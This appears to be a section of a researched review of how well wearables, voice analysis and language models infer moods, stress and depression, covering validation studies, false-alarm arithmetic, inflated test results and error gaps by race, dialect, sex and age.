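Readings from wrist-worn devices are the weakest match for people's own ratings. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, gave students in the Netherlands a Garmin vivosmart 4 for 85 days and sent four short surveys a day to their phones. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated how stressed and tired they felt at that moment and, each morning, how well they had slept. For stress and tiredness, the researchers averaged the watch's readings over the half hour around each survey. They then checked whether each student's readings rose above or fell below their usual level when the student's ratings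 did.

| What students rated | What the watch reported | Students | Standardised association | Change in reading per extra point | Students with the opposite pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Stress score, 0–100 | 730 | 0.026 | +0.49 points | 35% |
| Tiredness | "Body battery", 0–100 | 781 | −0.082 | −1.55 points | 17% |
| Sleep quality | Time asleep | 709 | 0.26 | +20 minutes | 6% |

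The standardised association is the change in the watch reading, in standard deviations, when the student's rating rises by one standard deviation. For tiredness it should be negative, because the body battery is meant to run down as people tire. The last column is calculated from the average association and its spread between students, assuming, as the model does, that the spread follows a bell curve.

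If a student's self-reported stress rose from none to the top of the scale, the watch's stress score would rise by only about three points on average. Time of day made far more difference, as evening scores were 23 points higher than morning scores. For roughly a third of students, the watch's score probably fell slightly when they felt more stressed. Siepe and colleagues tried 15 combinations of window length and timing, and found at most a very weak link between the score and reported stress. The link for sleep was much stronger, even though students rated sleep quality and the watch measured sleep duration.

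The sample limits how far these findings apply to patients, because the study excluded people with moderate or severe depression, people in treatment for depression, and people with moderate or severe suicidal thoughts. Among the students who took part, the severity of depressive symptoms made no difference to the match, but few of them would have had severe depression. About four in five of the students eligible for the analysis were women.

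The watch is also old, since Garmin launched it in 2018, and a newer sensor might give cleaner readings. But a laboratory test of the same model suggests that age isn't the main problem. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues, 2025), 60 people rested and did stressful mental tasks while wearing the watch and a chest strap that recorded their heart's electrical activity. The stress score differed between the tasks and rest, and it correlated with the heart rate and heart rate variability from the strap, so the watch can measure a bodily response. But the score was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people said they felt, and plain heart rate did better.

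Siepe and colleagues suggest three explanations for their stress result, one being that the watch detects arousal, which rises with excitement as well as distress. *Are you stressed or just excited?* supports this explanation. In that study, 95 healthy students wore Garmin watches for 28 days and reported their moods five times a day. Higher stress scores went with moderately and strongly positive moods but not with negative ones, and lower scores went with feeling calm or relaxed. The paper calls the name "Stress Score" incorrect and misleading to consumers.

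It suggests that the score mainly measures relaxation, because the score relies on parasympathetic activity. That explains why enthusiasm raises the score, but tense and angry moods should then raise it too. Perhaps healthy students reported too few of these moods for a link to appear. Enthusiastic people may also talk and move more, which would raise their pulse whatever they felt.

Another explanation is that the watch's stress readings and the student's own reports measure different things. Siepe and colleagues cite a study in which heart rate and stress readings from the same Garmin model rose after a vaccination, even in people who noticed no side effects. The readings can therefore reflect a physical response that the wearer doesn't feel.

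The third is faulty measurement. About 57% of the stress readings fell between 0 and 25, and an unusual number were exactly 25, the top of the range that Garmin labels as rest. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the software is designed to keep users happy by limiting how often it reports stress. They can't check, because the formula is a trade secret. If they are right, the readings leave out some real variation.

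The season may also matter. The link with self-reported stress was weaker in the two groups of students who took part in summer, and in one it was zero on average. The links for tiredness and sleep were stronger in those groups, so a general fault in the watches is unlikely. Nobody has a good explanation for this yet.

### Mood over days and weeks

Phones can collect text for much longer than one conversation. In September 2026, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* reported that language models had predicted from teenagers' smartphone data that depressed moods would emerge within days. Isaac Treves, who led the study, hopes to build an app that nudges teenagers towards more positive thoughts before a depressive episode.

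The announcement's summary of this finding omits the sample size, the definition of a depressed mood and the error rate, all of which determine the value of such an app. If depressed moods are uncommon, most alerts from even a fairly accurate model would be false. If some teenagers score high every week, a weekly questionnaire score would also be easier to predict than a single bad afternoon.

Earlier work on teenagers' typing shows that a pattern can be real across hundreds of people even when most individual flags are false alarms. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than six million pieces of text that teenagers had typed on their phones. Those with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour used suicide-related language more often. In the published version, the researchers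 read all 8,247 flagged entries from one group of 208 teenagers. Most did not express serious, current suicidal thoughts of the writer's own, and the entries included jokes, exaggeration and messages supporting a friend.

Text carries some information about daily mood. *Adolescent Social Communication Through Smartphones* followed 30 young people for a month and analysed 22,152 of their messages. Lower daily mood was associated, on average, with language that focused more on the self and the present.

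*Scalable depression monitoring with smartphone speech* reports a stronger result for mood over weeks. In this study, 284 German-speaking adults recorded 3,151 weekly voice diaries and filled in the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire about recent symptoms. A model using the diaries' words explained 35% of the variation in scores. Adding voice features and other word-based features barely reduced its average error, from 4.45 points to 4.39 at best.

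But 128 of these adults had major depression and 156 did not, so presumably much of the variation was between people. A model could score well by identifying who was depressed, even if it couldn't detect whether someone was better or worse than last week. The Garmin study compared each student with their own average, which is a harder test and closer to what a mood tracker has to do.

### Faults in self-report

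Self-report has faults, so a company could reply that its sensor is right and the self-report is wrong. *Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries* starts from the limitations of self-report for tracking depression frequently, and proposes that language models score short video diaries instead. Siepe and colleagues point out that their single question about stress can't capture everything people mean by the word.

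A single question contains more random error than a long questionnaire, and random error makes two measures appear less related than they are. The standard formula for this effect is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the report × reliability of the sensor)

Reliability here is the share of a measure's variation that isn't random error. If the watch's readings and the students' answers each had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be half the true one, so the stress result of 0.026 would imply a true correlation of 0.052, which is still tiny. If the true correlation were 0.5 and the watch made no random errors, the students' answers would need a reliability below 0.003 to bring the result down to 0.026, which would mean they answered almost entirely at random.

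That is hard to believe, because the same students' answers to a single question about sleep matched the watch ten times as closely. The stress question was at a disadvantage because its ratings averaged only 2.4 out of 7, so many answers were near the bottom of the scale. But a typical student's stress ratings varied about as much from survey to survey (a standard deviation of 1.18) as their sleep ratings did from morning to morning (1.21).

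Faulty memory is a bigger concern in some studies than in others. The students reported their stress in the moment but rated their sleep from memory, yet the sleep ratings matched the watch best. The social media users in Li and colleagues' study looked back at posts up to a year old, so some of the mismatch could come from users forgetting what they meant.

Missing answers are harder to dismiss. A typical student in the Garmin analysis missed a third of the surveys, and 42% of the stress readings were missing, partly because the watch gives no stress score during exercise. The researchers also left out anyone with less than a quarter of the possible data. If students tended to skip surveys at their most stressful moments, the true link could be stronger than the measured one. A company couldn't show this from the same data, though, because it doesn't include how stressed students felt when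 they skipped a survey.

Some people have trouble naming their feelings, and some don't notice that they are tense until their shoulders hurt. A sensor could in principle pick up something that such a person misses. Siepe and colleagues allow for this possibility, since a measure that has little in common with self-report may add information to it. To show that a sensor does this, researchers would have to check it against a later outcome that is measured independently of both the sensor and the momentary report. For example, they could test whether high stress scores on days when people reported no stress predicted worse symptoms a month later. Until somebody runs such a test on a given product, there is no way to tell whether those scores reflect feelings people missed or false alarms.

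Agreement with self-report can also be weak evidence that an inference is accurate. *Measuring activation during behavioral activation therapy* studied adolescents in a treatment that encourages people to do more rewarding things. A language model rated how active they were from short texts they wrote in daily surveys, and its ratings matched their answers to a questionnaire. Some agreement was almost guaranteed because both measures came from the adolescents' own accounts. Phone location data offered a more independent check. Adolescents who visited more places and spent less time at home reported being more active, but distance from home was unrelated to how active they said they were.

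### When a mismatch counts against the sensor

When an app's inference differs from what a user reports, whether the inference is wrong depends on what the app claims to measure. If the app tells users that they feel anxious, their own answers are the best evidence available, and a mismatch counts against the app. An employee might not answer candidly in a survey that a manager could read, but there needs to be a specific reason like this to doubt a user's answer.

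If the app reports only a raised pulse, the user can feel calm without contradicting it. The right check is a better heart sensor, like the chest strap in Rosenbach and colleagues' test. A claim about hours of sleep should likewise be checked against sleep laboratory measurements. Siepe and colleagues cite a review which found that Garmin watches may overestimate sleep, and students' ratings of how well they slept could not have shown this.

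The 0.026 result is therefore strong evidence that Garmin's score doesn't measure perceived stress, at least on this watch, but we can conclude little from it about whether the score tracks the nervous system. Most people who see the word "stress" on their watch will probably take it to mean the feeling, so the name implies something the sensor can't support. The MuSE result limits voice tools in a similar way. A tool could truthfully tell speakers that they sound agitated, because listeners would often agree, but it has no basis for telling them that they feel agitated.

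A mismatch with what people say they feel is stronger evidence of error for text models. In the social media study, writers, strangers and models all answered the same question about the same post, so a mismatch can't come from measuring different things. Unless the writers had forgotten what they meant, any stranger or model that disagreed with them misunderstood the post.

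## Diagnostic studies of depression and anxiety detection

Diagnostic studies test whether a model can identify people who have a disorder, whereas comparisons with self-report test whether it can detect what someone felt or expressed at a particular time. Mood at one moment doesn't show whether someone has depression, since a person with the disorder may laugh sincerely at a joke and a person without it may cry all afternoon. Under the American criteria, major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, and one of them must be low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. Someone can therefore have depression without feeling especially sad.

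Apps use momentary feelings as evidence of a disorder, which is somewhat reasonable. People with depression have low moods more often, so a month of check-ins reporting low mood is more useful to a clinician than one evening of low mood. Short check-ins are also much easier to collect than diagnostic interviews.

In *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care*, Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues (2026) ran recordings through an emotion recogniser that other researchers had trained on the IEMOCAP actors. They gave its scores for emotions such as "happy" and "sad" to classifiers for depression, anxiety and attention problems, along with measures of pitch, pauses and grammar. In a dataset of stressful and neutral tasks, the recogniser gave stressed speech higher scores for "happy" and lower scores for "sad" than unstressed speech. A classifier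 can learn to use that difference even if the scores are wrong about the emotion, but an app that displayed them as feelings would probably mislead its users.

Some products move from inferring mood to detecting disorders on very little data. *A Conversational Platform (Okaya) for Multimodal Digital Biomarkers* (So, Sobolev and Menvielle, 2026) describes a check-in app whose chatbot asks about wellbeing, emotions or recent experiences. The team extracted 66 features from the user's face, voice and words, and six of these correlated significantly with PHQ-9 scores. Three of the six were readability formulas, which measure much the same thing. If the team tested all 66 features, chance alone would produce about three significant correlations. The study had only eight participants, and one of them supplied 38 of the 62 sessions.

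### How depression changes speech

*Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, October 2026) is a scoping review of 68 studies, 56 of which covered depression. Several changes recurred across countries and recording methods, though not in every study. People with depression tended to speak more slowly and quietly, pause longer or more often, and say less. Their pitch tended to be lower or less varied, and their prosody flatter. Fewer studies examined word choice, and these generally found more negative and self-focused language.

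The evidence for lower pitch is weaker than this list suggests. Cantor-Cutiva, Carrillo-González and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment*, pooled six studies and found that average pitch was only 1.82 hertz lower in people with depression, or around 1% of a typical speaking pitch. The difference could easily be chance. Pitch could still vary less in depression, which would fit the common description of a flat voice, but the pooled result doesn't cover variation.

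Drugs for mental illness can cause some of the same changes in movement and alertness as the illness itself, and Uy and colleagues found that studies often failed to report or control for medication. If patients take such drugs and the comparison group doesn't, a model could partly learn to detect the treatment.

The choice of speaking task also matters. One study in the review found that people's speech revealed loneliness when they described a picture, but not when the same people told a story freely. Of the 68 studies, 54 (79%) used controlled tasks such as reading a passage, holding a vowel or answering set questions. Only three (4%) captured speech passively during ordinary life. Two of those analysed phone calls by people with bipolar disorder, and the third used a wrist-worn device to detect speech in older adults with depression. There is therefore very little research on apps that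 listen in the background.

Most of the studies were small, with a median of 104 participants. Sixty of them tested their models only by repeatedly splitting their own data, and two (3%) used an independent sample or another dataset. Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, found external validation in 12 of 37 evaluations (32%). They excluded studies with fewer than 50 participants, labels based only on self-report, or flawed data splits, which probably explains much of the difference between the two percentages. Only three of the 37 evaluations took place in a working clinical or community setting.

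Anxiety has received far less attention than depression. It was an outcome in nine of the studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed, and in one of the 37 evaluations that Muntean-Codrea and colleagues included. The direction of speech changes was also less consistent. A large online study found only weak links between anxiety severity and negative emotional words, speaking time and small irregularities in loudness. *Association Between Digital Biomarkers of Health and Anxiety*, a review and meta-analysis of studies using wrist-worn devices, found that most studies involved young adults and few examined physical activity.

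### The largest voice study

The largest sample in Uy and colleagues' review, 14,898 people, comes from a test of a commercial tool called Kintsugi Voice. For *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them $5. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, then answered the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds on their own device. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and held shares in it.

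The final sample was a small part of the 85,530 people who enrolled. The team excluded 64,058 people who did not meet its eligibility criteria and another 6,574, or 31% of those eligible, because their audio was invalid. An app would have to ask users with invalid audio to record again, or give them no answer.

The team trained a neural network on 10,442 people and tested it on the other 4,456. The network gave each recording a score from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5631 meant "signs of depression detected", and one below 0.4449 meant "not detected". The 920 people whose scores fell in between, about 20% of the test group, got the result "further evaluation recommended".

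Among the 3,536 people who got a definite result, sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity 73.5%, with a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more counting as depression. When the undecided group is included, only about 58% of the 4,456 people tested got a definite, correct result.

Mazur and colleagues report that people for whom the model gave an uncertain result had an average PHQ-9 score of 9.7, with a standard deviation of 6.1, compared with 9.7 and 6.7 for the whole test group. They therefore included people with very low and very high scores, so the model's uncertainty seems to come from their voices rather than from how close their scores were to the cut-off. Half of the people the model missed scored 13 or more, so they were not all borderline cases either.

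Sensitivity was 74% for women and 59% for men, while specificity was 69% for women and 84% for men. The model was therefore less likely to flag men than women, whether or not they had a high score.

Mazur and colleagues argue that a tool like this could help because, by some estimates, fewer than 4% of primary care visits include depression screening. A voice tool adds little clerical work, and they intend it to support clinicians, not to diagnose by itself. These are reasonable grounds for testing it in clinics. But the model was trained to predict the answers to a nine-question form, so the obvious alternative is to give patients the form.

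### What a flag would mean in general use

In this study, 69% of flags were correct, but that figure depends on the unusual sample, in which about 46% of those with a definite result had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. Suppose 1,000 people use the tool and 10% would score that high, which is close to the 8.6% that Mazur and colleagues cite for major depressive episodes in the United States. If everyone got a definite result, the tool would correctly flag 71 of the 100 people with high scores. It would also flag about 239 of the other 900, so only 23% of its flags would be correct.

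The next table adds the undecided results, assuming that the tool is undecided about 20% of people with and without high scores.

| Result | PHQ-9 of 10 or more | PHQ-9 below 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 57 | 191 | 248 |
| Undecided | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 23 | 529 | 552 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A clinic that followed up everyone flagged or undecided would see 448 people to find 77 with high scores. A flag raises the chance of a high score from 10% to 23%, and a clear result lowers it to about 4%. But if the app told flagged users that it had detected signs of depression, it would be wrong about three times out of four.

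The chance that a flagged person has depression itself is probably lower still, because the questionnaire also makes mistakes. Mazur and colleagues put the PHQ-9's own sensitivity and specificity at 88%. Suppose that the voice result depends only on whether a person's score is high, and not on their true diagnosis as well. Then

sensitivity for depression = 0.88 × 0.713 + 0.12 × 0.265 = 0.66

specificity for depression = 0.88 × 0.735 + 0.12 × 0.287 = 0.68

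If 100 out of 1,000 people had depression, the voice tool would correctly flag 66 of them and wrongly flag 287 others, so 19% of its flags would be correct. Giving the same 1,000 people the PHQ-9 would produce 88 correct flags and 108 false ones, so 45% would be correct. A voice tool would therefore be most useful for people who can't or won't complete the PHQ-9, but a study that recruited only people who completed it can't show how well the tool works for that group.

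### Depression in WhatsApp messages

A much smaller Brazilian study, *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* (Otani, Aguiar and colleagues, 2026), reported much higher accuracy. It trained seven models on messages from 86 people and tested them on 74 others from a separate institution. Both groups included outpatients with major depression and healthy volunteers. Diagnoses in the test group came from a structured psychiatric interview.

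The test participants sent one voice message counting from 1 to 10 and another describing their past week. The models used 68 acoustic features and ignored the words. At best, they classified 33 of 36 recordings correctly (91.67%) for women describing their week and 28 of 35 (80%) for men counting. Because the samples were small, the usual 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 78% to 97% for women and 64% to 90% for men.

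Each figure is the best result from seven models, so chance may have raised both, as in the FEEL benchmark. A developer with only the training data would naturally have chosen k-nearest neighbours, because it did best in cross-validation on that data. This model labels a piece of sound by comparing it with the most similar training examples. The table gives its accuracy beside the best result for each task.

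| Task | Sex | Recordings | Best of seven models | Model that did best in training | Always "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the past week | Women | 36 | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Describing the past week | Men | 36 | 75% | 61% | 56% |
| Counting from 1 to 10 | Women | 37 | 84% | 81% | 57% |
| Counting from 1 to 10 | Men | 35 | 80% | 63% | 57% |

The results for women remain fairly good, but those for men fall close to what a model would score by classifying everyone as healthy. Otani and colleagues suggest that men may express less emotion in their voices. A simpler explanation is that the training data included only eight men with depression.

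Even the scores in the fifth column may be too high. The models classified short segments of sound, and a recording was classified as depressed if enough of its segments were. Otani and colleagues describe the cut-off as the line that best separates the healthy and depressed groups, and they show it on the test recordings. If they chose the cut-off using those recordings, the scores are probably higher than they would be with new users.

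Another problem with the training messages is that patients had sent theirs to their doctors or the doctors' secretaries while they had symptoms, whereas the healthy volunteers chose messages from their daily lives. The models could therefore have learned how people sound when they talk to a doctor's office, which is irrelevant to depression. This probably didn't raise the test scores, because everyone in the test did the same two tasks.

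Otani and colleagues compared people with diagnosed depression, most of them at least moderately ill, with volunteers who had no mental disorder. This sample doesn't support their view that their accuracy is comparable to that of the PHQ-9. Even if their best result for women held in a general population where 10% have depression, only 52% of those flagged would have it.

### How test results become inflated

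Putting recordings of the same person in both the training and test data is a problem for any emotion model, but it is worse for diagnosis because all of a person's recordings have the same label. If the training data contain ten seconds of Maria's voice labelled "depressed", a model that recognises her voice will label every other clip of her correctly without detecting depression. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues excluded 32 evaluations for this reason and kept 37. They removed one of the 32 only after peer review prompted them to recheck the data splits.

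A model trained to detect depression from speech can easily learn to recognize the speaker instead. In *Method Matters*, Vilenchik, Cwikel and colleagues (2025) plotted the output of a general speech encoder for a few patients at an Israeli pain clinic. The recordings grouped mainly by the speaker's sex and identity, with no visible grouping by depression.

Results are usually more modest when researchers recruit only patients and keep each person's recordings together in either the training or the test data. Min, Yeum and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, recorded interviews with 92 people with bipolar disorder for up to a year. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC for detecting moderate to severe depression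 was 0.76 using speech and 0.54 using only age and sex. The AUC for detecting whether a patient had become depressed again since the last visit was 0.70 using speech. Detecting such a change is closer to what a monitoring app needs to do, but only 24 of the 212 follow-up visits involved one.

Recruitment can also inflate accuracy. In a case-control study, researchers recruit people with a clear diagnosis and compare them with people who are clearly well. An app's users also include people who are grieving, exhausted or mildly depressed, and these are the hardest to classify.

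Excluding people with mid-range depression ratings can increase a model's apparent advantage over guessing, as Vilenchik and colleagues' data show. Their model was right about 66.6% of the clinic's patients, when always answering "depressed" would have scored 64.2%. It reached 66.6% by calling almost everyone depressed, including 84% of those who weren't. The team then kept only the 52 women who had rated their depression at 1, 9 or 10 on a 10-point scale. Accuracy was about the same, at 65.3%, but half of these women had depression, so guessing would score only 50%. The model's advantage over guessing therefore rose from 2.4 to 15.3 percentage points.

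In the same 52 women, the answer to that single rating question identified depression with 86% accuracy, far better than the voice model. The comparison favours the question because the researchers had used the answers to select the women. Adding the voice features raised accuracy to 92%, but the researchers calculated that a gain that large would occur about one time in ten even if voice added nothing.

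An interviewer's questions can also reveal whether a participant is depressed. DAIC-WOZ, one of the most widely used datasets for detecting depression, contains 189 interviews in which people talk to an animated character controlled by a hidden person. That person could choose questions based on what the participant had already said. Someone who mentioned a past diagnosis of depression might get follow-up questions about symptoms or treatment that other participants didn't. A model given the full transcript can learn to detect those questions, so it could score well without analysing how the participant speaks. An app that asks everyone the same questions would not provide this clue.

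Lyberatos and colleagues used only the participants' speech from DAIC-WOZ, which removes the most direct clue, the interviewer's questions. Answers such as "about two years ago, when I started therapy" may still reveal much of the question. Other text models could have the same problem. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a meta-analysis, found an average accuracy of 80%, with the highest accuracy in studies of structured clinical interviews. People in such interviews talk about their symptoms, which is a legitimate reason for better results, but the interviewer's questions may also have helped. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was only 71% in the 16 studies that reported it.

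Another weakness of DAIC-WOZ is that its labels come from the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without the question about suicidal thoughts. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues excluded the dataset because no clinician had assessed the participants. Its classes are also unbalanced, so a model that called everyone healthy would be 75% accurate. Vilenchik and colleagues cite a voice model that reached 85% on this dataset.

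### Language models as screeners

A general language model can estimate a questionnaire score from a transcript without training on depression data. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates are stable and whether the reasons the models give can be checked. They used recordings of 111 people in Scotland who talked for a minute or two about daily life during the Covid-19 lockdown. On the same day, each person completed the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, which gives separate anxiety and depression scores from 0 to 21.

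The team ran each transcript three times through three small open models from 2024 (Phi-4, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), asking for scores and the keywords behind them. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when runs agree perfectly and near 0 when they agree little. With human transcripts, Phi-4 and Gemma were very consistent, at about 0.9 or higher, while Llama scored 0.75 for anxiety and 0.82 for depression.

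The team repeated the test with automatic transcripts from three versions of Whisper, which got 8.6% to 10.1% of words wrong. Phi-4 and Gemma remained consistent, and their average scores changed by a point or less. Llama's consistency fell to 0.36 for anxiety and 0.38 for depression with the least accurate transcripts, so the same recording could get quite different scores on different runs.

Transcription errors slightly improved one result. Phi-4's anxiety scores correlated with people's own scores at 0.47 when it used human transcripts and at 0.50 when it used the least accurate automatic ones. Loweimi and colleagues think this is because Whisper tends to delete hesitations such as "erm", which Phi-4 had treated as signs of anxiety. Many of the speakers were older adults, who may hesitate for other reasons.

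A model can score consistently and still be wrong. Across all the transcripts, scores from Phi-4 and Gemma correlated with the questionnaire at between 0.38 and 0.56, which is useful for describing a group but leaves large errors for individuals. The study didn't measure sensitivity or specificity, and few participants scored in the clinical range, so it can't show how many alerts from such a system would be right. Larger and newer models might do better, but they would need the same tests.

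More than 93% of the keywords from Phi-4 and Gemma appeared in the transcript, compared with 77% to 81% of Llama's. Llama often gave clinical phrases such as "lack of motivation" instead of the speaker's words. But a keyword's presence in the transcript doesn't show that it affected the score. Researchers could test that by deleting the keywords from the transcript and checking whether the score changes.

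Models also gave similar scores while citing different evidence. With human transcripts, Phi-4's and Gemma's depression scores correlated at 0.84, but their depression keywords had an overlap of only about 0.1 to 0.15 (shared keywords divided by all distinct keywords in the two lists). If each model cited ten keywords, an overlap of 0.1 would mean that they shared about two. Loweimi and colleagues warn against presenting one model's keywords as the reason for a score, and suggest trusting only keywords that recur across models or runs. Recurrence is a weak safeguard, though, because "erm" was common in all three models' anxiety keywords. A clinician can at least use the keywords to find the relevant part of a transcript to read.

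### Wearables and depression

Watches are better suited to detecting depression than momentary emotions, because disturbed sleep and reduced activity are common in depression. In *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression*, a meta-analysis in *JMIR Mental Health*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that wearable models are highly accurate at detecting depression but only moderately useful for predicting depressive episodes. For prediction, the pooled sensitivity was 86% and the specificity 65%.

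The prediction figures come from only three datasets, so they are weak evidence of how performance varies between devices or populations. The models would also give many false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 people were about to have an episode, the models would correctly warn 86 of them and wrongly warn 315 others, so 21% of warnings would be right. That share is slightly lower than the voice tool's, despite the models' higher sensitivity, because specificity affects it more when most people are well.

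Liu and colleagues rated the overall risk of bias as low to moderate and found no sign that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. The rating is fairly reassuring about how researchers carried out the studies, but Liu and colleagues say that reliance on retrospective and public data limits how far the results apply. Even a well-run study of an old public dataset can't show how a watch would perform for new customers. Accuracy also varied with the study design, the type of model, the input data and the reference used for depression, so a single average is a poor guide to any particular product.

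*Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring*, another review, which also covers brain and muscle sensors, gives a less favourable picture of the research. It found accuracy of 78% to 94% in controlled settings, but 67% of the studies had fewer than 100 participants, 89% were proofs of concept, and only 23% had tested their results in an independent group.

Unlike a single screening visit, a watch can also repeat its prediction indefinitely. With a specificity of 65%, a person who isn't heading for an episode has a 35% chance of a false warning each time. If the app made a new prediction every month and its errors were independent, 82% of such people would get at least one false warning within four months (1 − 0.65⁴). The true share would probably be lower, because false warnings would tend to recur in the same people, such as those with unusual sleep or night jobs.

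## Differences in error between groups of people

People who get repeated false warnings may share a trait, such as a dialect, a deep voice or a prescription. An average over all users can't show this, and neither can a separate accuracy figure for each group. Suppose an app screens two groups of 100 people for depression, and 20 people in each group have it. If its only errors are missing 10 people with depression in group A and wrongly flagging 10 people without it in group B, the app is 90% accurate for both groups, but all the false warnings go to group B.

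| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Non-cases left unflagged | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
| Specificity | 80% | 90% |

The app is right about 80 people in each group, but it misses four people with depression in group A and 12 in group B. Its accuracy is the same for both groups because it also raises eight fewer false alarms in group B, and accuracy counts a false alarm the same as a missed case.

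Kintsugi's voice tool was less sensitive for men (59%) than for women (74%), but its overall accuracy was higher for men (about 75%, against 71% for women, based on figures from Mazur and colleagues). Sensitivity was also lower for people aged 60 and over (63%) than for younger people (72%). It was almost the same for Black (72%) and White (71%) participants.

### Race and dialect in text

The clearest racial gap appears in a study of Facebook posts. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) compared the status updates of 868 Black and White American users, matched by age and gender, with their PHQ-9 scores. The researchers trained one model on Black users' posts and another on White users' posts, then tested both models on both groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

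| Model trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variation in scores, and 0.13 for less than 2%. Training on Black users' posts made no difference to the results for Black users, which doesn't fit the usual explanation for such a gap, that the model was trained on too few examples from the group it fails on. Larger samples might still help.

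Part of the cause is that familiar signs of depression didn't indicate it in everyone. White users wrote "I", "me" and "my" more often when their depression was more severe, but Black users did not. Black users also used these words more overall, so a model that treats them as a warning sign could overestimate depression in Black users who are well. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black users' language, or may show in features the study didn't examine, such as tone of voice.

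Findings conflict on whether frequent use of "I" is a marker of depression in Chinese text. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that "I" contributed little to its model, perhaps because depressed Weibo users often drop the subject of a sentence. *Natural Language Processing for Depression Prediction on Sina Weibo* found that depressed users wrote "I" more often.

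Models can also mislabel emotion because they misread dialect. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) tested models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. Nearly half were rich in features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), such as omitting "is" in "She a nurse". Only African American annotators fluent in AAVE set the reference labels for those tweets.

SpanEmo, a popular text encoder, wrongly detected anger in 60% of anger-free tweets rich in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), compared with 25% of other anger-free tweets. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake much less often (12% on average), but its rate was 2.8 times as high on AAVE-rich tweets as on the others. It also missed joy four times as often in AAVE-rich tweets. Swearing seems to be one reason, since it influenced the models and the annotators from outside the community more than the AAVE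 speakers. A model trained on outsiders' labels can therefore misclassify a friendly insult as anger.

The exact rates deserve some caution. Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo gave it a score of 0.05 or more, and such a low cut-off makes false positives more likely. One or two people labelled each AAVE-rich tweet, and nobody asked the writers what they had felt. But the low cut-off alone wouldn't explain why SpanEmo wrongly detected anger so much more often in one dialect.

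Another test of GPT-4o-mini found the opposite pattern by race. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) tested the model on the DAIC-WOZ interviews, giving it one labelled interview as an example. The model's balanced accuracy was 84% for African American participants, 69% for Hispanic participants and 66% for White participants. However, only nine of the African American participants and three of the Hispanic participants had depression, so one more correct answer among them would raise sensitivity by 11 percentage points in the first group and 33 in the second. GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, so neither test establishes how large the gaps are in the models that chatbots used in late 2026.

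A user's dialect may affect a chatbot's reply even when the app infers their emotion correctly. Developers tune chatbots with reward models, which score possible replies by how likely people are to prefer them. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that these models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for African American Language, and that they steered conversations towards mainstream English.

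### Sex, age and language in voice models

Pitch differs between men and women, and depression models often rely on it. *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health* (Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari, 2024) ranked 88 acoustic features from 107 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Four of the five features most closely related to depression were measures of pitch, and all five were among the 20 that best separated women from men. If more women than men in the training data have depression, a model can learn to treat a higher voice as a sign of depression.

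Error doesn't always differ much between the sexes. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of software that combines words and voice from calls between members of an American health plan and their case managers. In 671 calls held back for testing, the software's agreement with a depression questionnaire was almost the same for women (a concordance correlation of 0.53) and men (0.54). Agreement varied more by age, from 0.47 at ages 40–64 to 0.61 at 65 and over.

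Social disadvantage made more difference. Agreement fell from 0.61 for people from the least vulnerable areas to 0.44 for those from the most vulnerable, and the average error rose from 3.8 to 4.6 points. Only 51 people were in the most vulnerable group, but the development data showed a similar fall. The study had no data on race. Its table gives sensitivity and specificity as exactly 72% in every subgroup of the test calls. This looks like the overall figure repeated, so it can't show whether the software missed more people in some groups.

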